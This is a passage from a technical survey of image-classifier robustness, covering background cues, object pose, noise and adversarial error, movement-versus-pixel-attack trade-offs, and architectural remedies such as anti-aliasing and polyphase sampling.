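$$\frac{P(\text{bear}\mid o,b)}{P(\text{dog}\mid o,b)} = \frac{P(\text{bear})}{P(\text{dog})} \times \frac{P(o\mid\text{bear})}{P(o\mid\text{dog})} \times \frac{P(b\mid\text{bear})}{P(b\mid\text{dog})}$$

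Suppose the two animals are equally common in the dataset, and the blurred shape fits both equally well. If sea ice is 20 times as common in pictures of bears as in pictures of dogs, the odds favour a bear by 20 to 1, and "polar bear" is right about 95% of the time. A classifier that ignored the ice would be right 50% of the time. In a sharp picture, the shape might favour the dog by 1,000 to 1. The ice then lowers those odds to 50 to 1, and "dog" is still right about 98% of the time.

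A classifier can give the background too much weight and label a clearly visible dog on ice as a bear. It can also weigh the background correctly for its dataset but fail on pictures taken elsewhere. In a village with sled dogs, ice is no longer evidence for a bear, and a rule that was right 95% of the time may be wrong for most animals. Researchers call a feature like the ice a spurious cue because it predicts the label in the dataset but isn't part of the object.

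A standard network classified about 35% of the ImageNet-9 test images correctly in their original form but incorrectly when the object was pasted onto a random background. Xiao and colleagues conclude that correct classification of these images depends on their original background. The 35% is probably an overestimate, because the pasting itself must cause some of the errors. Xiao and colleagues also found that a network trained on random backgrounds was much more robust to background changes but less accurate on ordinary photographs, as expected if backgrounds carry real information. More accurate ImageNet networks were better at classifying backgrounds alone, but they lost less accuracy when the background was misleading.

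A one-pixel shift leaves both the object and its surroundings practically unchanged, so a classifier that used context sensibly would keep its label.

### Objects in unusual poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) removed the background altogether. They rendered three-dimensional computer models of 30 objects from traffic scenes, such as a school bus and a traffic light, against a single colour, the average of ImageNet's pictures. They tested Inception-v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. It labelled 83.23% of the pictures correctly from ordinary viewpoints, so the objects' artificial look can't have been a serious obstacle.

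They then placed each object at random positions, distances and angles. For the median object, the network classified only 3.09% of the pictures correctly. Some of the errors come from size, because the random positions put some objects far from the camera and others too close to fit in the frame. Orientation must also matter a great deal, since the network did far better on ball-shaped objects, which look much the same from every angle.

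Alcorn and colleagues also changed one parameter at a time. They started from random poses that the network had labelled correctly and tried 100 new values for each parameter. The table gives the typical share of new values that caused an error and the typical size of the smallest change that caused one. Yaw, pitch and roll are rotations about three different axes.

| Parameter | New values that fail | Smallest failing change |
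|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance from the camera | 81% | 5.4% of the area of the box around the object |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

Position therefore mattered less than distance or angle, although shifts of a few pixels could still cause a failure. These pictures have no informative background to lose and no artificial border that moves with the object, so an unfamiliar view can cause failures without those changes. However, the figures describe fragile cases, because the network was right in so few random poses that many of the starting points were probably already close to a failure. Turning an object in space can also expose a different side of it, which rotating a flat photograph can't do.

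The same team found that AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4% of them. They suggest that the training photographs may lack such poses, which would affect every network trained on them. The AlexNet figure is little evidence of shared weaknesses, because AlexNet mislabelled 99.67% of random poses anyway.

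Alcorn and colleagues gave a better demonstration by adding misclassified poses of the 30 objects to AlexNet's training data. The network's error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but its error on seven other objects from the same classes was still 89.2%. It had learned to recognise particular buses and cars from all sides, which helped little with ones it had never seen.

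*ObjectNet* tests similar changes with real photographs. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues asked paid workers to photograph objects in their own homes, with randomly chosen instructions for the object's rotation, the background and the camera's viewpoint. The dataset has 50,000 test images in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. On the shared classes, ImageNet networks published between 2012 and 2018 performed 40 to 45% worse than on ImageNet. Position is unlikely to be the reason, because the objects in *ObjectNet* are mostly centred and fully visible. We can't work out from the overall drop how much is due to rotation, background or viewpoint, because all three vary together. But Barbu and colleagues recorded the instructions for every image, so a tester can compare images that differ mainly in one factor.

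### How people compare

People can recognise objects in unusual poses if they have enough time. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) showed rendered objects without a background to 24 people and a range of models. Each picture came with two possible labels, so guessing would be right half the time. With unlimited time, people chose correctly for 98.9% of the rotated objects, taking about two seconds on average. The best of five vision-only networks reached 70.1%, although all five were almost perfect on upright objects.

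The choice of images put the networks at a disadvantage. Another network, a large EfficientNet, had mislabelled nearly half of the rotated pictures, and its wrong answer served as the second option. On the rotated pictures that the EfficientNet had labelled correctly, the best network's score rose to 82%, which narrowed the gap with people, who were right nearly 100% of the time.

Ollikka and colleagues reported that EfficientNet failed on 14.5% of random rotations, far below Inception-v3's 97% failure rate in the earlier study. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the earlier study also varied distance and position. EfficientNet had also trained on about 300 million additional images, which probably included many more poses.

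When people saw each picture for only 40 or 150 milliseconds, their accuracy on rotated objects dropped towards the networks' level, a much larger drop than for upright objects. Ollikka and colleagues take this to mean that recognising an unusual pose requires extra mental steps. Even at these short viewing times, people and networks tended to make different mistakes.

Among vision-language models, Gemini 1.5 Flash chose correctly for 97.7% of the rotated objects, close to the human score, while the GPT-4, Claude and SigLIP models did clearly worse on rotated objects than on upright ones. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models got perfect scores in Qiu and colleagues' naming test, but each rotated picture appeared beside an upright one, so those scores don't show that the gap has narrowed.

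### Moving only the object

In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) come closest to a sweep with the background held still. They tested five object detectors, programs that draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. In photographs from COCO, a standard collection for this task, they cut out one object, filled the hole, and put the object back rotated, resized or moved. The table gives averages over the five detectors for the altered objects. "Performance kept" is average precision, a combined score for finding objects and avoiding false alarms, as a share of its value on the original pictures.

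| Change to the object | Performance kept | Change in missed objects | Change in boxes reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged | 105% | −8.5% | +4.6% |
| Moved | 94% | +16.4% | −9.3% |
| Shrunk | 81% | +106.2% | −18.9% |
| Rotated | 57% | +93.5% | −30.2% |

(The summary in *ContextShift* prints the 16.4% with a minus sign, but the separate results for the five detectors average to an increase.)

Rotation reduced average precision the most, while shrinking added slightly more missed objects. Detectors kept 94% of their performance when objects were moved, which requires the same cutting, filling and pasting as rotating them. This editing therefore probably explains only a small part of the loss under rotation. The comparison isn't exact, because each test used a different selection of photographs.

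The smallest rotation was 45°, so these results don't show what happens at 5° or 10°. Performance fell sharply at 45° and 90°, partly recovered at 180°, and worsened again at 270°, so a curve that falls steadily with the angle would not fit these results.

Zlotnikov and colleagues attribute the missed objects mainly to detectors failing to propose any box in the right place, rather than proposing one with low confidence. Their evidence supports this better for shrinking than for rotation. Shrinking reduced the share of objects with a suitable box by 7.7% and the confidence of the remaining boxes by 1.2%. For rotation, the two reductions were nearly equal, at 1.6% and 1.4%.

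They also replaced the background without changing the object. The detectors kept 95% of their performance on average with a plain colour behind the object, and between 78% and 93% with new natural scenes, depending on the detector. Rotating an object by 45° or more reduced performance more than replacing its background. A classifier may depend more on the background than a detector does, because it gives one label to the whole picture instead of examining separate regions.

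In these tests, performance was best for objects in moderately common settings and worse in both rare and very typical ones. Bersch and colleagues instead found a steady decline. Zlotnikov and colleagues measured compatibility by how often an object and a type of scene occur together, so the two studies ordered backgrounds on different scales. The same pattern appeared in unaltered photographs, where average precision was 23 to 35% lower for the least compatible fifth of objects than for the middle fifth. The least compatible objects may also be smaller or partly hidden, and nobody controlled for this in the unaltered photographs.

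### Reading the shape of a curve

The shape of a sweep curve can suggest which cause to investigate first. The suggestions below are hypotheses based on how networks process images. None of the studies above tested whether the shape alone identifies the cause.

| Shape | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Ripples that repeat every 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels of shift | aliasing | repeat the sweep with cyclic shifts, where agreement should return to 100% at the full subsampling factor |
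| A smooth fall with angle or size | a limited range of learned poses or sizes | move only the object, or compare typical and atypical images |
| A sudden drop where padding first appears | the artificial border | change the padding, or add the same border to the unmoved image |
| A fall under enlargement as the surroundings leave the frame | reliance on background | hide the surroundings at the original size |

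Ripples are easy to miss. A sweep in steps of 12 pixels can't show a pattern that repeats every two or four pixels. The usual margin of 16 pixels on each side is too small to reach a shift of 32, the total subsampling factor of many convolutional networks. Shifting a 224-pixel input by up to 32 pixels in either direction requires an image at least 288 pixels wide. If the tester shifts a large photograph before shrinking it to a quarter of its width, a ripple that repeats every 32 input pixels will repeat every 128 pixels of the original. Vision transformers should show a period equal to their patch width, often 16 pixels. In a sweep with half-pixel steps, agreement may also rise at every whole pixel because of interpolation blur rather than the network.

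A smooth fall is the least informative shape, because blur and loss of detail can produce one too. The curve also averages many images, so it can slope gently even if each image's prediction flips abruptly at a different angle. Plotting the probability of the true class for a few single images will show whether it falls smoothly for each one. If the learned range is the cause, the classifier should stay accurate at larger rotations for classes that people photograph from many angles than for classes that nearly always appear upright.

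If a drop begins at the angle where the spare margin runs out (about 8.9° of rotation with the common ImageNet preparation), the tester can repeat the test with a wider margin. The border is the likely cause if the drop then begins at a larger angle, but not if it still begins at the same one.

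## Does robustness to noise go with robustness to movement?

A noise sweep raises the standard deviation $s$ of the added noise in steps. Nothing in the picture moves, so an unfamiliar pose or an artificial border can't cause the changes in prediction. The sweep measures roughly how far the images are from the point where their predicted label changes.

### Noise and the distance to the boundary

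A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of $n = 150{,}528$ numbers, so one can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A decision boundary separates the points that get one label from those that get another. Suppose that the boundary near a correctly labelled image is flat and lies at distance $d$, and let $w$ be the direction (a vector of length 1) that leads straight to it. Noise $\eta$ causes an error if it carries the image further than $d$ in that direction, i.e. if $w \cdot \eta > d$. Gaussian noise has the same standard deviation $s$ in every direction, so

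$$P(\text{error}) = P(w \cdot \eta > d) = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{s}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. An error rate of 1% means that $d$ is about $2.33s$.

The noise has a typical length of $s\sqrt{n}$, or about $388s$, so a typical noisy copy is 167 times farther from the image than the nearest error, which is at distance $d$. Random noise spreads over 150,528 directions, and only one of them, $w$, matters here. With $s = 0.1$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, $d$ is 0.23. Someone who knew $w$ could reach the error by changing each pixel value by only 0.15 of a grey level, if the change could be spread evenly over all of them.

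In this simple model, the accuracy curve for a set of images depends only on their distances from the boundary. The model can't describe very strong noise, because its error rate, $\Phi(-d/s)$, never exceeds one half, while a real classifier with 1,000 classes can be wrong almost every time.

### ImageNet-C

The usual noise test is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published together with ImageNet-P. It applies 15 kinds of corruption, each at five severities, to ImageNet's validation images. Three of the 15 are noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (which imitates the random arrival of light at a sensor) and impulse noise (which turns random pixel values fully dark or fully bright). *ConwayNet* (2026) gives the formulas and extends each scale to nine steps, keeping the ImageNet-C severities as the first five.

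| Severity | Gaussian noise, $s$ | In grey levels | Shot noise on mid-grey, standard deviation | Impulse noise, values replaced | Errors under Gaussian noise if $d = 0.23$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 20 | 0.09 | 3% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 31 | 0.14 | 6% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 46 | 0.20 | 9% | 9.8% |
| 4 | 0.26 | 66 | 0.32 | 17% | 18.6% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 97 | 0.41 | 27% | 27.0% |

The last column applies the flat-boundary formula to a single image and ignores clipping. Even the mildest noise level is visible to a person, so ImageNet-C tests moderate to heavy noise.

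The file format can change the results a great deal. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested Inception-v3 networks on the published JPEG files and on images with the noise added in memory. The table gives percentage accuracy under Gaussian noise, averaged over the five severities.

| Training | Noise added in memory | Published JPEG files |
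|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40.3 | 36.6 |
| With Gaussian noise | 67.5 | 40.3 |

Training with noise raised accuracy by 27 points when the noisy images were tested directly from memory, but by less than 4 points when they were first saved as compressed files. At the highest severity, the noise-trained network's accuracy fell from 57% on the images in memory to 10% on the files, although a person can hardly see the difference between the two versions. The network had become robust to one exact kind of noise, which compression changed slightly.

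### How noise errors relate to adversarial examples

Real networks have curved boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested whether the formula still works for them. For each test image, they estimated the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies are misclassified, then used gradients to search for the nearest error. For most images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that error was close to what the formula gives for a flat boundary. They concluded that adversarial examples need no special explanation, because a network that makes even a few errors on noisy copies should have errors very near the original image.

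A theorem supports part of this conclusion without assuming that the boundary is flat. If a share $\mu$ of an image's noisy copies are errors, with $\mu$ below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within

$$-s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

of an error. For $\mu = 1\%$ and $s = 0.1$, this distance is again 0.23. No training method can get around the limit except by reducing the errors in noise.

But the theorem concerns the noisy copies, not the original image. A network could be right everywhere inside a sphere around the image and wrong everywhere outside it. If 1% of the noisy copies fall outside, the sphere's radius is about $390s$. The noisy copies lie close to an error, as the theorem requires, but the original is 167 times further from one than the flat model predicts. Whether the original image has a nearby error depends on the shape of the boundary, and the evidence for this is experimental.

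The experiments also include exceptions. An MNIST network trained against small worst-case pixel changes became more robust to them but not to noise. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, the flat model predicted an error towards "miniature poodle" at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for the poodle.

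The link also doesn't extend to every corruption. Training with noise and training against worst-case pixel changes both made networks less accurate on foggy and low-contrast images. At the most severe contrast reduction on CIFAR-10, the network trained against pixel changes was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for the standard network.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, distinguish ordinary test errors from adversarial ones. In an artificial task where they knew the true boundary between classes, ordinary test errors lay near that boundary, on pictures that people also find hard. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere, often on easy pictures. Training with Gaussian noise removed roughly 90% of the adversarial errors, and those that remained tended to be near the true boundary. This fits Ford and colleagues' view that training in noise pushes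 errors away from ordinary images, but it also means that the two kinds of error occur in different places before such training.

### How current models cope with noise

Early convolutional networks were clearly worse than people at recognising noisy pictures. Ford and colleagues cite a 2017 comparison by Dodge and Karam as evidence. Training on noisy images didn't fully solve the problem. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained with $s = 0.15$ reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but 77.5% on noisy test images.

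*Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (Kim, Kawano and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest recent comparison. It tested 1,174 pretrained models on ImageNet pictures with added Gaussian noise. The table shows some of the vision transformers it tested, all trained with the same general recipe. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Model size | Patch width | Input width | Unaltered | With noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
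| Tiny | 16 | 224 | 75.46 | 40.34 | 35.1 |
| Small | 16 | 224 | 81.39 | 62.43 | 19.0 |
| Base | 8 | 224 | 85.80 | 73.50 | 12.3 |
| Base | 16 | 224 | 84.53 | 71.19 | 13.3 |
| Base | 32 | 224 | 80.71 | 65.31 | 15.4 |
| Base | 16 | 384 | 85.99 | 70.89 | 15.1 |
| Large | 16 | 224 | 85.84 | 76.62 | 9.2 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that larger patches and smaller inputs make a model more robust, and that both matter much more than model size. They base this on how far each model rises or falls in the ranking of all 1,174 when noise is added. This measure is questionable because a model near the bottom has little room to fall and a lot of room to rise. Measured by accuracy, the larger patches in this group did worse, and model size made the biggest difference. The accuracy results give more support to the claim about smaller inputs, since the 384-pixel model was more accurate on unaltered pictures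 but slightly less accurate with noise.

CLIP models lost somewhat more accuracy to noise than comparable transformers trained on labels. Kim and colleagues traced this mainly to preprocessing, since CLIP's software divides pixel values by smaller constants, which enlarges the noise. When they fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on Caltech-101, a small dataset of object images, replacing the constants raised accuracy on noisy images from 76.9% to 86.9%. Accuracy on clean images also rose, from 91.7% to 95.4%, so some of the gain may come from easier fine-tuning. On ImageNet-C, *SwordBench* (2026) found that CLIP's accuracy dropped visibly starting at severity 3 for Gaussian noise and severity 4 for shot noise. The benchmark leaves out severity 5 because the noise often hides the object.

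Models that answer questions about pictures can tolerate more noise. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), the language model GLM-5.3, fitted with a vision component, answered exam-style questions from the benchmark MMMU-Pro. Noise up to $s = 0.10$ caused no measurable loss of accuracy, while noise of $s = 1.0$ lowered it from 62.7% to 41.3%. These results are hard to compare with image classification, because a question's wording can help with the answer and a diagram can stay readable under noise that hides fine texture. The test also didn't measure prediction agreement, only accuracy.

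Larger and more accurate models tend to be more robust to both noise and one-pixel shifts, so we might expect the two kinds of robustness to be correlated across models. But improving one won't necessarily improve the other.

### Why movement is a different test

Let $\Delta$ be the change in the pixel values when the picture moves. With a flat boundary, the label flips if

$$w \cdot \Delta > d$$

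Noise robustness depends only on $d$. Robustness to movement also depends on how much of $\Delta$ points towards the boundary.

Suppose neighbouring pixels in a photograph typically differ by 10 grey levels. A one-pixel shift then has a length of about 15, the same as noise with $s = 0.04$. If the shift's direction were random, its component towards the boundary would be only about 0.04, and an image with $d = 0.23$ would keep its label. But the direction isn't random, and if it leans towards the boundary by just over one degree, the component is 0.3 and the label flips. Two networks with identical noise curves can therefore differ in whether they withstand the same shift.

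Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, measured this effect of direction. They deformed images smoothly, as if each were printed on a rubber sheet with its edges fixed, so that pixels near the centre moved by about one pixel on average. They then compared the change in the network's output $f$ with the change caused by noise of the same length:

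$$R_f = \frac{\langle \lVert f(\tau x) - f(x) \rVert^2 \rangle}{\langle \lVert f(x + \eta) - f(x) \rVert^2 \rangle}$$

Here $\tau x$ is the deformed image, $\eta$ is the noise, and the brackets denote the median over test images and random draws. An $R_f$ of 1 means the output changes as much under a deformation as under noise. For the flat boundary above, $R_f$ would compare $w \cdot \Delta$ with the value expected for a random direction.

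Before training, $R_f$ was about 1 in every network they tried. After training, it fell to between 0.01 and 0.1 in modern networks but stayed near or above 1 in most tests of two simple ones. Networks needed about 1,000 training images before $R_f$ began to fall, and standard data augmentation made only a small difference. Across 15 designs trained on CIFAR-10, test error followed

$$\text{test error} \approx 0.2\sqrt{R_f}$$

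with a correlation of 0.97. An $R_f$ of 0.01 corresponds to an error of about 2%, and an $R_f$ of 0.1 to about 6%.

Stability to deformation alone did not correlate strongly with test error, so dividing by the noise response matters. But the division also makes $R_f$ a poor measure of robustness, because a network can have a low $R_f$ by being highly sensitive to noise. If a network's squared output change is 1 under deformation and 10 under noise, its $R_f$ is 0.1. If another network's changes are 2 and 100, its $R_f$ is only 0.02, although its output changes more in both tests. A correlation across designs also can't show that lowering $R_f$ would reduce a particular network's error. Because the deformations keep the edges of the picture fixed, the result doesn't directly cover shifts or rotations of the whole frame.

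### Training against pixel changes

In adversarial training, the developer searches for the most damaging small change to each training image and trains the network on the changed images. Usually, no pixel value may change by more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. If robustness were a single property, networks trained this way should also be more robust to movement. Engstrom and colleagues tested this with their grid search. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

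| Dataset and training | Unaltered | Worst translation | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62 | 66.17 | 24.71 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10, against pixel changes | 80.21 | 59.02 | 20.98 | 6.02 |
| MNIST, standard | 99.31 | 89.80 | 70.98 | 26.02 |
| MNIST, against pixel changes | 98.65 | 34.13 | 72.03 | 1.20 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 12 points and left the network almost as vulnerable to combined rotation and translation as before. The adversarially trained network was also less accurate under translation or rotation alone, mostly because its ordinary accuracy was lower. Of the images that each network initially labelled correctly, the adversarially trained network still labelled 74% correctly under the worst translation, compared with 71% for the standard network. For rotation, the shares were 26% and 27%.

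On MNIST, the training did harm. Accuracy under the worst translation fell from 89.80% to 34.13%, although accuracy under the worst rotation rose slightly.

### Is there a trade-off?

Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *You can't have it all*, argue that improving robustness to random rotations or translations reduces robustness to worst-case pixel changes, and vice versa. They measured both as agreement with the original prediction.

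Training CIFAR-10 networks on larger and larger rotations raised agreement under rotation but lowered agreement under pixel attack. For a network trained on rotations of up to 180°, an attack limited to two grey levels per pixel value lowered agreement by more than 50%. The average distance to the decision boundary also shrank as networks became more stable under movement. Conversely, adversarial training with a larger $\varepsilon$ lowered agreement under rotation and translation. The pattern appeared on four datasets. Training first on translations and then against pixel changes didn't help, because the second stage undid the gains of the first.

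They also prove a trade-off for an artificial problem. Each input has one feature that matches the label with probability $p$, and many faint features that together identify the label with at least 97% accuracy. A "movement" rearranges the faint features, and the attacker may change each of them just enough to make it look like the other class. In the later version of the paper, *Can we have it all?*, the result is

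$$A_{\text{movement}} \le (1 - A_{\text{attack}})\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where the two $A$'s are the accuracies under random movement and under attack. If $p = 0.7$, a classifier with 70% accuracy under attack can have at most 70% under movement, while one with 60% under attack can reach 93%.

However, the proof in the earlier version gives the same limit for accuracy on inputs that haven't moved. The conflict in this problem is therefore between resisting the attack and using the faint features, and movement plays little part in it. The theorem also can't show how much photographs depend on features that a small pixel change can reverse, so the experiments are better evidence.

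In *Pareto Adversarial Robustness*, Sun, Li and Lin (2021) confirmed the trade-off for rotation and translation, but found that stronger training against pixel changes made networks more robust to local deformations, which displace pixels slightly in small regions. They also trained networks on a mixture of all the attacks, adjusting the weight of each during training. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, averaged over several attack strengths.

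| Training | Pixel changes | Local deformations | Rotation, translation and similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.82 | 9.34 | 57.28 |
| Against pixel changes | 70.24 | 72.29 | 18.94 |
| Weighted mixture | 51.65 | 80.38 | 66.36 |

The mixture beat standard training in all three columns, so a network can become more robust to both noise and movement at once. But the mixture also lowered accuracy on unaltered images. In a second experiment, a network trained with a similar mixture was 79.69% accurate on these images, compared with 91.43% for the standard network.

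The last column probably makes all three networks look more robust than they are. Sun and colleagues used gradients to search for damaging rotations, the method that found few failures in Engstrom and colleagues' tests. Training may also make gradients less useful for some networks than for others, which would distort the comparison. A grid search on the same networks would settle both questions.

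### Reporting noise and movement

A single robustness score that averages noise and movement would hide cases like the MNIST network, which became more robust to pixel changes but lost most of its tolerance of translation. A report should therefore give separate curves for noise and for each kind of movement.

Separate curves can still miss failures that occur only when the picture is both noisy and displaced, as with a tilted camera in poor light. In the flat-boundary model, movement uses up part of the distance to the boundary, and the error rate under noise becomes

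$$\Phi\left(-\frac{d - w \cdot \Delta}{s}\right)$$

If an image has $d = 0.23$, noise with $s = 0.1$ causes errors in 1% of its noisy copies. A small rotation that moves the image 0.1 closer to the boundary doesn't change the label by itself, but it raises the error rate under the same noise to about 9%. Similarly, Engstrom and colleagues found that the losses in accuracy roughly added up when they combined worst-case pixel changes with rotations and translations. They didn't test random noise, so the size of the combined effect for an ordinary camera remains to be measured.

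A simple combined test repeats the rotation sweep at three noise levels, for example $s = 0$, 0.08 and 0.18, and compares every result with the same reference predictions. The noise should be added after the rotation, because interpolation would otherwise average some of it away.

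## What makes predictions more stable, and at what cost?

A developer can make predictions more stable by changing the training, the network's design, or the way the trained network labels images. A comparison of these methods also has to include computing time and accuracy on unaltered images, because high agreement alone doesn't make a classifier useful.

### Training on transformed images

The simplest remedy is data augmentation, in which the program randomly rotates and shifts the training images. Engstrom and colleagues compared this with a harsher method, worst-of-10 training, in which the program applies ten random transformations to each image, runs the network on all ten results and trains on the one with the highest loss. This makes training about six times slower. The table gives accuracies in per cent for the ranges described earlier (rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to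 roughly 10%).

| Dataset and training | Unaltered | Random | Worst translation | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.62 | 60.93 | 66.17 | 24.71 | 2.80 |
| CIFAR-10, random augmentation | 90.02 | 90.92 | 79.01 | 76.33 | 58.90 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of 10 | 91.34 | 92.35 | 83.01 | 81.82 | 69.17 |
| ImageNet, standard | 75.96 | 63.39 | 60.42 | 44.98 | 31.42 |
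| ImageNet, random augmentation | 65.96 | 68.60 | 45.72 | 47.25 | 32.90 |
| ImageNet, worst of 10 | 76.14 | 73.19 | 61.18 | 61.06 | 52.76 |

Random augmentation helped a great deal on CIFAR-10 and raised grid-search accuracy on MNIST from 26.02% to 95.79%. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by 10 points on unaltered images and by almost 15 points under the worst translation, and raised it by only 1.5 points under the worst combination.

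Worst-of-10 training did much better on ImageNet, raising accuracy under the worst combination by 21 points without lowering ordinary accuracy. Nearly all of this gain came from rotation, since accuracy under the worst translation rose by less than one point. Standard ImageNet training already includes random crops, and without them accuracy under the worst combination was only 16.52%.

### Why accuracy can rise under perturbation

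The ImageNet network trained with random augmentation was 2.6 points more accurate on randomly transformed images than on unaltered ones. This is probably because almost all of its training images had black areas at the border and some interpolation blur, so clean, sharp images differed slightly from those it was trained on.

The padding experiments on CIFAR-10 support the claim about borders. A network trained with black padding scored 90.25% on unaltered images and 91.09% on transformed ones. A network trained with mirrored padding, which leaves no black corners, did better on unaltered images, scoring 92.25% on them and 91.05% on transformed ones.

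Borders don't explain everything, though. When Engstrom and colleagues put every ImageNet picture on a black canvas, the unaltered images had black borders too, but accuracy was still higher on the transformed ones (67.75% against 64.60%). The worst-of-10 network also trained on transformed pictures, but it did better on unaltered ones. So training on rotated and shifted images doesn't make the 10-point loss on ImageNet unavoidable, and the cause of the loss remains unclear.

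### The limits of learned stability

Augmentation helps mainly with pictures altered in the same way as the training pictures. Azulay and Weiss found this for random crops, and the networks above lost up to 19 points when only the padding changed. *Alias-Free Convnets* adds a test with the corrupted pictures of ImageNet-C. For networks that had to learn their stability, the share of accuracy lost to the worst fraction-of-a-pixel shift grew from 5% to as much as 23% at the highest severity. (The text attaches these figures to AFC, apparently by mistake, since AFC lost nothing.)

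A more direct approach is to penalise changed predictions. Let $x$ be a training image, $x'$ a transformed copy and $y$ the true label. The program then minimises

$$\ell(f(x'), y) + \lambda\, D(f(x), f(x'))$$

The first term is the usual loss on the transformed copy. The second term, which needs no true label, measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. If $\lambda$ is too large, the network can reduce the total loss by giving every image nearly the same answer.

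*Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* reports that an invariance-inducing penalty reduced the error on worst-case transformations of CIFAR-10 images by about 20% in relative terms, without increasing computation. For example, an error rate of 30% would fall to about 24%.

### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang's remedy blurs each feature map before the network discards positions. He tested three blur filters in each of nine ImageNet networks, and accuracy rose in all 27 cases. The table shows the results for the strongest filter, which averages over five positions in each direction. Agreement here means that two randomly shifted copies of an image get the same label.

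| Network | Accuracy | With blur | Agreement | With blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.55 | 56.58 | 78.18 | 82.51 |
| ResNet18 | 69.74 | 71.38 | 85.11 | 88.25 |
| ResNet50 | 76.16 | 77.04 | 89.20 | 91.31 |
| ResNet101 | 77.37 | 77.92 | 89.81 | 91.74 |

For ResNet50, the blur raised agreement by 2.1 points and accuracy by 0.9. Moving to ResNet101, which has twice as many layers, raised agreement by only 0.6 points. Blurring also reduced prediction flips between neighbouring video frames by 22% for translation, 17% for rotation and 16% for scaling, although Zhang designed it only for translation. This fits the view that aliasing contributes to flips under all three transformations.

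The blur adds little running time. In a small VGG network, the largest filter that Zhang tried added 12.3%. Running the same network on every possible shift of a CIFAR-10 picture and combining the results would take 1,024 times the computation.

The gains from blurring and augmentation partly overlap. On CIFAR-10, VGG's agreement was 88.1% with neither, 96.6% with augmentation alone, 98.1% with the strongest blur alone and 98.8% with both. When Zhang let the network adjust the blur filter during training, agreement fell by 0.5 to 1.1 points. Ordinary training rewards correct labels but doesn't directly reward stable ones, so it does little to preserve a filter that helps only stability.

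However, blurring removed only about a fifth of ResNet50's disagreements. Azulay and Weiss's criticism that later nonlinear steps create new aliasing helps explain why so many remain.

### Choosing which positions to keep

Choosing which positions to keep is an alternative to blurring. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) introduced this method, called adaptive polyphase sampling (APS). A layer that keeps every second row and column has four possible sets of positions to keep. APS keeps the set whose values are largest overall, while an ordinary network always keeps the first set.

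In the earlier max-pooling example, the row 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 contains two candidates, 0 1 0 1 and 1 1 1 1. Shifting the row by one place swaps them, but APS picks 1 1 1 1 both times. The kept values may still appear at shifted positions, but this makes no difference after the final averaging.

Any rule works if it depends only on the candidates' content, not their order. *Learnable Polyphase Sampling for Shift Invariant and Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2022) replaces the fixed rule with a learned one. In figures that Shifman and Weiss collected for ResNet-18, the learned rule reached 69.11% accuracy and the fixed rule 67.6%, both with 100% agreement under cyclic shifts. The figures come from separate papers, so differences in training may explain some of the gap.

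APS guarantees stability only for cyclic shifts by whole pixels. A half-pixel shift changes the values in all the candidates, so the guarantee no longer applies.

### Networks without aliasing

To keep predictions stable under shifts by fractions of a pixel, the network has to avoid aliasing throughout. AFC makes three main changes to a ConvNeXt-T to achieve this. Before subsampling, it uses a Fourier transform to remove all frequencies that would cause aliasing. It scales each layer's values by one common factor instead of scaling each position separately. It also replaces the usual activation function with a quadratic polynomial, $a_0 + a_1x + a_2x^2$, with learned coefficients.

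Squaring a feature map doubles its highest frequency, so the network must first compute the map on a finer grid, and 1.5 times as fine is enough. If the original map contains frequencies up to 0.5 cycles per pixel, its square contains frequencies up to 1. On the finer grid, those between 0.75 and 1 turn into false frequencies between 0.5 and 0.75. The network then removes everything above 0.5, which includes all the false frequencies, and returns to the original grid.

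*Alias-Free ViT* applies the same ideas to XCiT, a type of transformer. Transformers use attention to combine information from different tokens, usually by comparing the tokens with one another. XCiT compares channels instead. For each pair of channels, it multiplies their values at every position and adds up the products. This sum stays the same when the image shifts, because both channels shift together.

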